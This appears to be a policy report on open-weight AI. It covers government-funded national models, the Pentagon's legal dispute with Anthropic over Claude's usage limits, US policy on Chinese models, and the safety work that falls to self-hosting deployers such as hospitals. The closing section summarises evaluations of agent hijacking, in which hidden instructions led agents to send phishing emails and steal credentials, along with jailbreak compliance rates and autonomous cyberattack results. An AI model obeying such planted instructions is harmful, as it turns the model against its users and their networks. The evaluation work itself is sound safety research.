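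Some governments fund models because developers have little commercial reason to work on languages with few paying customers. In December 2023 Singapore announced a programme worth S$70 million (about US$52 million) to extend SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore, which runs the project, trained its first small models from scratch. It later adapted foreign open-weight models, first Llama and Google's Gemma and then, in November 2025, Qwen. The Indonesian technology company GoTo used SEA-LION to build its Sahabat-AI models. Adapting existing models gives Singapore better language coverage for much less than the cost of training a new one, but it still depends on foreign developers for the next base model.

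Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest case of a country paying to build skill. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. The team estimated that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that is about $18 million, before salaries and failed runs. Besides the model, Switzerland got a published training recipe and engineers who have trained a large model.

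None of these national models shows much sign of heavy commercial use. Only one of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August was an open-weight model from outside China. A model for French civil servants or Romansh speakers could serve them well without appearing on that list. But a government that wants its companies to stop relying on foreign models needs them to choose the national one, and so far companies have mostly chosen models on price and ability.

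### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also want independence from a supplier in its own country. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the federal district court in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the Department told Anthropic that autumn to remove all its limits on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

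On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that his department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without its limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer then ordered the products removed within 180 days.

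Anthropic sued the government in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Department of War in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The appeals case concerned a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology that poses a "supply chain risk". The law defines this as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise manipulate it to spy on its users or disrupt its use. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over Claude was a risk of this kind. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two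 sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Department could not be sure the model would work as needed.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California paid more attention to what Anthropic could do after delivery. It found that the company had no access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. Anthropic could not see directly how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The refusals the government complained of included an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the court saw no evidence that the agency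 suspected malice.

The findings about control are easier to reconcile than the results. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed copy, but it had shaped that copy through training, and it could shape the next version or refuse to supply it. The majority was right that this gave Anthropic a form of power over the customer. It is much less obvious that openly disclosed restrictions resemble sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for stretching the idea of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

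On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

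### What open weights would have changed

The table compares Anthropic's means of restraining the Department with those of a developer whose open-weight model the Department ran itself.

| Means of restraint | Claude on government systems | A self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the model | Only Anthropic could change it | The government could train it away |
| Live monitoring | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and blocked nothing | Whatever the government installed |
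| Terms of use | Two prohibitions, which Anthropic could not enforce technically | Any terms in the licence, with the same difficulty |
| Refusal to supply | Anthropic could withhold new versions | The developer could withhold new versions but not recall the old one |

Open weights would therefore have changed less about daily operation than the dispute suggests, because the government version of Claude already ran where Anthropic could not see it. But they would have let the Department retrain the model and keep it after a dispute. A permissive licence would also have removed the need to negotiate, since the Department could simply have downloaded the model.

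If the Pentagon had used an open-weight model, the supplier would have had no power to limit its use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. A developer that publishes weights may have the same knowledge, but it has no say over a military user and may never learn that it has one. The public would also have been less likely to hear about the disagreement, since Americans learned which limits the Pentagon would not accept because a company could refuse.

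Owning the weights would not have made the model predictable either. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An open-weight model can also refuse a lawful order or misread one. The Department could retrain the model, but would first have to find the fault.

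### US policy on Chinese models

American politicians found it easier to limit the government's own use of Chinese models than companies' use. In June 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China committee proposed barring federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). That December Congress used the annual defence act to tell the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

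For companies, the most discussed tool has been the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a company on the list, and licences are hard to get. In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the administration had not gone ahead, because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

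Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List probably would not have kept Americans from using its weights. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the list as a way to block access to a laboratory's technology. But Zhipu is already on the list, and its GLM 5.2 still sold well on Vercel's American gateway in July. The list can make it harder for a developer to buy chips, but it does much less to keep people from using weights the developer has already published.

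On 8 July, eight days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported that officials were also considering limits on companies' use of Chinese models. K3 then increased the pressure for limits. By 20 July, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, officials had explored options including security warnings, new supply-chain rules and an executive order that would have made any American company hosting a Chinese model guarantee its security and accept liability if someone later compromised it. Earlier versions of these ideas had failed because other officials feared they would harm innovation, but several of those officials had since left. The administration now reportedly preferred to discourage use gradually, through government purchasing, threats of listing and publicity.

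A coalition of 25 companies responded with an open letter in favour of open weights. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla among the signatories. OpenAI joined a few days later, while Amazon and Anthropic stayed out. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said separately that American firms should be free to use Chinese models and that the widespread fear of hidden "backdoors" in them was a misconception. He had a commercial reason to say this, since Nvidia sells more chips when models are cheap. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stay out, since it loses customers to open-weight models.

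Much of the US government's case against the Chinese developers concerns distillation, training a model on the output of another, usually more capable one. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the developers hid behind proxy networks and broke the American companies' terms of use.

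This is mainly a complaint about harm to American developers. If Moonshot copied abilities from Claude, that wouldn't make Kimi K3 more likely to leave an allergy out of a hospital's summary, but it would create a legal risk for the hospital. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction companies found guilty of this kind of copying. American hosts might then have to stop dealing with those companies, and the hospital might have to find another model quickly.

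Meanwhile, a September bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had still not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou instead describes a mixture of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American models.

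### Where the policy stood in November

On 18 November Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries the story, calls this a "name and shame" approach. It would discourage companies from using the models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

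Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The committees present the three companies as examples of a wider trend. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, and an assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law. Airbnb says that most of its AI work uses American models.

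The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Another recommendation is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The recommendations are not law. In late November 2026, an ordinary American company could still run Qwen or Kimi K3, and no general federal rule required it to tell its customers.

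### What does a model's origin imply?

DeepSeek's own app sends what users type to a company under Chinese law. Running DeepSeek's weights on one's own computer avoids this, because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot send anything by themselves. The surrounding software could still send data, so a careful deployer also checks that software and limits its network connections. With those precautions, self-hosting solves the problem of data going abroad, and a trustworthy domestic host solves most of it.

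In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration, after its cyber-security agency, NÚKIB, warned about data reaching the Chinese authorities. The warning exempted open models that an organisation runs locally, without any connection to DeepSeek's servers. The American disclosure plan would not make this distinction. It would apply to Airbnb, even though Airbnb uses Chinese models only through American providers.

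Self-hosting does not change how the developer trained the model. A model that avoids certain political subjects, or writes less secure code in some circumstances, will do so whether it runs in Hangzhou, Prague or Ohio. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such behavior. This is the best reason to be cautious about where a model comes from, but the warning is not evidence that the behavior exists. The same concern applies to some extent to every model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

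A model's origin becomes harder to establish as people modify it. A company can download Qwen, fine-tune it, rename it and sell it inside an American product, and the buyer may never know. A website notice would not help if the company posting it did not know which model its supplier had used. A list of the models inside each product would be more useful. The hospital would also want this list for safety reasons, because it cannot install a corrected version of a model it doesn't know it has.

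Claude's American origin did not reassure the Pentagon either. The appeals court majority objected to behaviour that Anthropic had trained into Claude, even though Anthropic had been open about it. A customer in the Pentagon's position wants to know what the developer trained the model to do, whether the developer can still affect it, and who will supply the next version. Knowing the country of origin helps with each of these questions but isn't enough to answer any of them.

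### Would a ban protect users or only raise their costs?

Supporters of restrictions point to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Small American carriers kept buying its equipment after a House committee warned about the company in 2012, because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China expect models to be harder to trace than radios, and replacing a model can take months. They add that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Supporters therefore argue that restrictions would cost less if imposed early, before firms have built much on Chinese models.

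The comparison is only partly convincing. A carrier depends on the manufacturer for spare parts and software updates, and an update can introduce a new fault or a means of spying. A downloaded model keeps working without either, and nobody in China can alter the copy. The comparison works better for future versions, because a firm that has tuned its prompts and tests to Qwen will find it easier to adopt the next Qwen than to switch to another model.

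A ban on business use would also do little about deliberate misuse. The committees describe an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model, and say that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars. These are serious dangers, but banning Airbnb from using Qwen would protect its customers only from faults in its own copy, since criminals could still download the same weights.

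Opponents say a ban would mostly benefit the large American laboratories. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told reporters that losing access to Chinese models would harm research, because scientists can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

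The cost would fall unevenly. A hospital that uses few tokens would pay little more each month for a closed model, and its main expense would be retesting its summariser. A firm that uses a billion tokens a day could pay tens of thousands of dollars more a month. Both might pay less by switching to an American open-weight model such as Nemotron or gpt-oss instead. But the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) finds that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. It presents this as part of the problem, because companies should not have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

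The case for a ban is strongest where a hidden fault could do great damage and the buyer can afford an alternative, as in weapons or power-grid control. It is weak for a customer-service assistant on American servers, where the worst likely outcome is a bad answer. In a hospital, the strength of the case depends on what the model does. A summary that a doctor checks against the notes carries less risk than an agent that can change prescriptions, whether or not the model is American.

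## Which safety tasks pass to an organisation that hosts its own model?

An organisation that hosts its own model takes over nearly all the safety work it would otherwise share with a supplier. A hospital, for example, has to do some of this work under any arrangement, because only it knows its patients, notes and staff. If it self-hosts, it no longer has a supplier that also filters, monitors and repairs the model.

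### From the first test to retirement

Developers test a model mostly for general ability and dangerous uses, before they know who will use it. Only a hospital that hosts the model can test whether it summarises that hospital's notes correctly. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises institutions to decide in advance which failures they would not accept and when staff should not use the system. The hospital also has to test different kinds of case separately, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a voice-based monitoring system with a completion rate of 94% for questions about daily activities but less than 10% for questions about treatments.

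A self-hosting hospital has to install its own filters for the model's inputs and outputs. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can bypass a filter published alongside them, but say such a filter still helps prevent accidents and gives deployers a starting point. The hospital also needs checks that no general supplier would write, such as a program that holds back any summary missing an entry from the patient's allergy list.

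Under every arrangement, the hospital decides what the model can access. A summariser has to read one patient's notes, but it doesn't need to change prescriptions or open other patients' records. Restricting its access accordingly helps even when the model misbehaves in a way nobody tested for. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends caps on tokens and on the model's use of other software, because an agent can get stuck in a loop and an attacker can run up the bill.

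The same survey recommends logging prompts and replies, along with the model version, the documents the system retrieved, the actions the model requested and whether a person approved them.

Logs also help to catch abuse. The supplier of a closed model can spot a pattern across many customers and close an account, but it probably wouldn't notice one hospital clerk drafting false insurance claims. The hospital might, and it can suspend the clerk. If the hospital runs the model alone, nobody else will check the logs for abuse.

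The table shows who can do each task. "Supplier" means whichever company sells the hospital access to the model.

| Task | Closed model as a service | Open-weight model from its developer | Open-weight model from an independent host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Developer in general, hospital on its own notes | Developer in general, hospital on its own notes | Developer in general, host for its own set-up, hospital on its own notes | Developer in general, hospital for everything else |
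| Filter inputs and outputs | Supplier and hospital | Supplier and hospital | Supplier and hospital | Hospital |
| Limit what the model may access | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Log and monitor | Supplier, within its data terms, and hospital | Supplier, within its data terms, and hospital | Supplier, within its data terms, and hospital | Hospital |
| Suspend abusive users | Supplier by account, hospital by person | Supplier by account, hospital by person | Supplier by account, hospital by person | Hospital |
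| Correct the weights | Developer | Developer, or a modifier on another copy | Developer, modifier or host | Developer, modifier or hospital, but the hospital must install the correction |
| Report incidents | Hospital to supplier, supplier to all customers | Hospital to supplier, supplier to its own customers | Hospital to host, host to its own customers | Hospital, to anyone it can find |
| Retire the model | Developer | Developer, for its own service | Host, for its own service | Hospital |
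| Choose training data, train and document the original model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Recall every copy | Developer, unless the weights have leaked | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The developer's work limits what others can do. For example, a hospital can fine-tune a model, but it cannot reliably document training data it has never seen.

### A fault found after six months

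Suppose the summariser has been running for six months when a pharmacist notices that a summary has left out a penicillin allergy. The hospital's filter missed the omission because the allergy was not on the patient's allergy list, and a nurse had only typed that the patient "came out in hives after amoxicillin". The model turns out to drop remarks like this in about one summary in a thousand. At a thousand summaries a day, about 180 patients have had a dangerous summary in those six months.

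Under every arrangement, the hospital first switches off the summariser or tells doctors to check every allergy themselves. It then has to find the other patients, which it can do only if it has kept the summaries and can match them to the notes. A supplier that deletes its records after 30 days could help with only about 30 of the 180.

The arrangements differ more when the hospital looks for the cause. With a closed service, the hospital has to persuade the supplier to investigate. A self-hosting hospital can run the same notes through the same weights as often as it likes. It can also run them through the model as it was before the medical software company fine-tuned it. If that version keeps the allergy, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. A customer of an independent host can do much of this too, by running the weights elsewhere to see whether the host's compression caused the error.

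Nobody appears to have measured how long such repairs take, so the delays below are rough estimates.

| Step | Closed service | Independent host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or restrict the summaries | Hours | Hours | Hours |
| Find the cause | Days to weeks, if the supplier cooperates | Days to weeks, with help from the host or modifier | Days with skilled staff, weeks if the hospital has to hire them |
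| Add a check outside the model | One to two weeks | One to two weeks | One to two weeks |
| Correct the weights | Weeks to months, or never | Weeks, if a modifier retrains the model and the host agrees to run it | Weeks, if the hospital or a modifier can retrain it |
| Retest | About a week | About a week | About a week |
| Get the correction to other hospitals | Days, through one central update | Days for the host's customers, unknown for others | Unknown |

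The outside check could search the notes for words such as "hives" near a drug name and send those cases to a doctor. Under any arrangement, it would let the hospital restart the summariser in about three weeks, including a week of testing. The choice of arrangement therefore affects this hospital's delay less than one might expect.

It affects other hospitals much more. A closed supplier can protect all of them with one correction, though it may decide that the fault is too rare to correct. At hospitals that downloaded the same weights, the model will keep leaving out allergies until each hospital installs a correction itself. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can cause related failures in many applications.

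### When an update breaks a working system

Updates can also cause faults. Suppliers change weights, safety filters and standing instructions after release, so Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Suppose the supplier of a closed model shortens the model's replies without telling customers, and the hospital's summaries begin to leave out doses. The hospital has changed nothing, so it has no obvious reason to test again.

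Self-hosting protects the hospital from this because its copy stays the same until the hospital replaces it. If the replacement does badly, the hospital can return to the old file the same day. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating every model update as a formal change, with pass marks set beforehand, documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. A self-hosting hospital can follow this advice without a supplier's agreement, but it also has to follow it for its own updates, including those to the software that runs the model.

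A customer of a closed service can get part of this protection by asking for a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and by testing continually. Running 200 test cases of 20,000 tokens each every night would use 4 million tokens a night and cost about $220 a month at the average 2025 price for closed models. The hospital would then learn of a bad update within a day but couldn't reverse it.

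### The accountability horizon

Many of these delays arise because nobody involved can see the whole system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of an organisation's view its "accountability horizon". An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away.

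This makes risks hard to manage, because a good assessment requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is "arguably not appropriate" for governing such systems.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the final user may not hear about a risk. A company further up the chain may keep the risk confidential, may not know it created it, or may have created only part of it. In the hospital's case, the developer might have trained the model to be brief, and the medical software company might have fine-tuned it on summaries that listed allergies in a separate box. Each choice is reasonable, but together they could produce a model that leaves allergies out of its summaries.

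Standing instructions cause a similar problem. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in the chain can add its own instructions without seeing the others'. Self-hosting lets the hospital read all the instructions its copy of the model receives, unless it has bought an application that hides them. The hospital still can't see the training data.

Developers that release open weights can also see much less of who uses their models and how. Cobbe and colleagues were writing mainly about AI sold as a service, where the developer at least has a customer and a contract. The developer of a downloaded model may have neither. Outsiders can't easily trace these users either. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge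 that public documents omit private deals. Such documents would also omit a hospital that downloaded Qwen without disclosing it.

Cobbe and colleagues' conclusion about risk management seems too strong for ordinary faults. The hospital can test whether a model leaves out allergies without knowing how the developer trained it. The horizon is a more serious obstacle when a fault appears only in conditions that nobody thought to test.

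### What the open-weight framework asks for

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al., November 2026) starts from the same problem. Earlier guidance was written for developers that could check their users' identities, monitor their use and withdraw a model. A developer that releases open weights has to do more before release and rely on others afterwards.

Most of the detailed requests concern developers. Tse and colleagues ask them to remove hazardous material from the training data. This is among the most durable safeguards because nobody can restore knowledge that the model never acquired, though a user can still supply it in a prompt. Before release, developers should also fine-tune their own model for harmful purposes to measure what an attacker could get out of it, and compare the result with what existing models already make possible.

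The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a "green" model with documentation and basic precautions. It should restrict or stagger the release of a "yellow" model and suspend the release of a "red" one. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released its GLM-5.3 gradually in August, with selected security partners testing the model first and the weights published last.

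After release, developers should monitor public copies of the model and learn from abuse of similar closed services. Organisations that modify, host or deploy the model each need internal controls suited to their role. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to move to deployers and the platforms that distribute models.

A hospital would find little more than this in the framework about its own job. The framework doesn't set out which tests a deployer should run, how quickly it should install a correction or how many staff it needs. This is partly because the framework covers only the most capable open-weight models and concentrates on misuse. Still, deployers get the least guidance even though they take on much of the work that developers can no longer do.

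The framework also leaves some larger problems unsolved. Tse and colleagues call it an "open question" who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model for harmful purposes. They say methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped, and they find that current safeguards inside the weights usually fail against someone determined to modify the model. Z.AI has an interest in sharing responsibility with the users of its models, but the framework still gives the heaviest duties to developers like Z.AI.

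### What internet scans found

There is little evidence on how well self-hosting organisations do most of these tasks. The best measurements cover basic tasks, such as keeping strangers off the server and installing security updates.

Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, has no built-in password protection. When installed directly on a computer, it normally accepts requests only from that computer. Other common ways of installing it can open it to the whole internet, often without the owner noticing. A stranger can then use the model at the owner's expense or delete it.

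Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, looked for such servers every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They scanned the entire range of IPv4 addresses, the most common kind of internet address, and asked each server that answered which models and which version of Ollama it had. The number of servers they found each day rose from 10,473 to 16,059. In total they saw 152,137 addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day and a tenth on at least 90 days.

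Other counts vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 servers without a password in February 2026. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that a scan by SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000, and that 48% of them could use tools, for example to run code or fetch live data. Some of the difference probably comes from whether servers are counted on one day or over many, since Xu and colleagues' total is more than nine times their daily figure. Some servers may also be decoys. In Censys' *Ollama Drama*, more than half of the open servers found were in one Amazon network, and Censys suspected that Amazon had set up many of them to study attackers.

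Xu and colleagues' figures on security updates are more worrying than the totals. For each of five known flaws, they identified addresses running a version of Ollama without the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared, some perhaps because their owners had replaced the whole machine. Of the addresses that remained, at most about 8% had upgraded. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on the server.

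A later flaw in Ollama could have let an attacker read the memory of a hospital's server, including other users' conversations, with three requests. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026 and that researchers made the flaw public on 5 May. An owner who installed every update promptly was protected about ten weeks before attackers could read about the flaw, but one who waited for a warning was still exposed when it became public.

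These scans can't detect well-protected servers, so they don't show what share of self-hosting organisations are careless. Many of the exposed machines are probably experiments. The model found most often, SmolLM2 with 135 million weights, is far too small for serious clinical work. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes self-hosted servers as lacking the central monitoring, access controls and abuse prevention of commercial services. The scans support this for thousands of servers, but not for self-hosting in general.

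### Do hospitals monitor their AI?

Surveys can reach organisations that scans can't detect, but they depend on honest and well-informed answers. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey of American hospitals, 51% of which responded. The survey covered AI that predicts events such as a patient's return to hospital, rather than models that write text.

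Among the hospitals that used such AI in 2024, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of it after putting it into use, including 58% that did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know, which is a poor sign because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites 58% as the share that monitored at all, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.

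Three-quarters of the hospitals reported that more than one internal group was accountable for evaluating the AI, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more faults than one, but each may also assume that another is doing a particular check, such as the one for allergies.

*Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had generative AI in their records systems in 2024. There is much less evidence on how well anyone monitors it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI claim success in live use without evaluating whether they achieved it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* likewise found few mature results from AI systems in routine care.

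### Staff and cost

*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that hospitals were more likely to test AI locally if they had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group. The researchers suggest that hospitals may skip local testing because of its cost and a lack of technical skill. Hospitals that build their own models may be among the more careful ones, though perhaps because they are also richer.

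Checking summaries by hand would cost the hospital far more than producing them. If a doctor spent ten minutes comparing each of ten summaries a day with the full notes, the work would take 50 hours a month and cost $5,000 at $100 an hour. A host would charge about $470 to produce all the month's summaries. The doctor would come across the allergy fault only about once in 100 days, and would have a one-in-six chance of missing it for the full six months. An automatic check could cover every summary for much less, but it could detect only faults that somebody had thought of.

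The hospital would pay for checks like these under any arrangement. Self-hosting adds the work of securing the server, installing updates, keeping logs and responding when something breaks. Two engineers, at roughly $30,000 a month, could probably do this during working hours. But even if they never worked at the same time, they would cover only 80 of the 168 hours in a week, and doctors need summaries at night too. A hosting company can spread the cost of night staff over all its customers.

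## How do self-hosted models misbehave, and can the deployer tell?

A self-hosted model can misbehave because of how its developer trained it, because somebody later fine-tuned or compressed the weights, or because of the tools and instructions the deployer added. Deployers can find common faults by testing the model on their own work. Rare faults take much more testing to find, and no available test can rule out a behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden.

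### Where a fault starts

The table gives a possible cause of the hospital's missing allergies for each origin.

| Origin | Possible cause | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Training rewarded short summaries | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | The example summaries left allergies out | The medical software company |
| Compression | Less precise weights made the model miss passing remarks | Whoever compressed the weights |
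| Tools and instructions | The hospital limited summaries to 100 words | The hospital |

The origin of the fault matters for blame because it shows who could have prevented it, and it also determines which repair will work. If the hospital's word limit caused the omissions, the developer did nothing wrong and switching models may not help. If the fault was in the released weights, every hospital that uses the model probably has it.

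Misbehavior often results from the model and the deployer's settings together. Giga's *Stop thinking out loud* (2026) describes an AI assistant that ran with its model's reasoning mode off so that it could answer faster. After Giga moved some of its deployments to the open-weight GLM-5.2, the assistant began including its reasoning in its replies. Before answering users, it told them what they were asking for and which rule applied. Giga had not seen this problem before the move, which suggests the model was a cause. But Giga had chosen the setting, and the model might have behaved properly with reasoning on.

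A hospital that has kept every version and setting can try to separate the causes by rerunning the same notes and adding the fine-tuning, the compression and its own instructions one at a time. But it needs many summaries, because a model can give different replies to the same notes. Suppose the released model omits an allergy in one summary per thousand and the fine-tuned model in two per thousand. The hospital would need about 23,500 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Producing them would cost less than $400 per model at the median hosted prices of November 2026, but it would be harder to find out which of the 47,000 summaries are wrong.

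### What tests of released weights have found

Many of the public tests of open-weight models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. One of its main subjects is agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by sending email. CAISI describes hijacking as an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or website, to make the agent do something harmful.

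In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow hidden malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

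TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developer's service, so the results are relevant to self-hosting. They don't show that open weights make models easier to hack, since one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open too. NIST had a political reason to publicise the results. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

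A later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it in a simulated workspace, using 31 publicly known hijacking attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI used the most effective attack for each model and situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used a program that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

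In its security tests, CAISI left on the filters that American developers run around their closed models, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, so the comparison reflects the filters as well as the weights. It fairly represents what a customer gets from a closed service and what a hospital gets from a download, but the hospital might close some of the gap by installing a filter.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers framed a request. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 also attempted every kind of attack that testers set it. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a small, poorly defended simulated company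 network.

These refusal tests mainly measure how useful a model would be to a criminal, and they barely indicate whether it will leave out an allergy. They do matter to the hospital if it gives the model tools, because a hijacked agent that can attack a network is more dangerous than one that can't.

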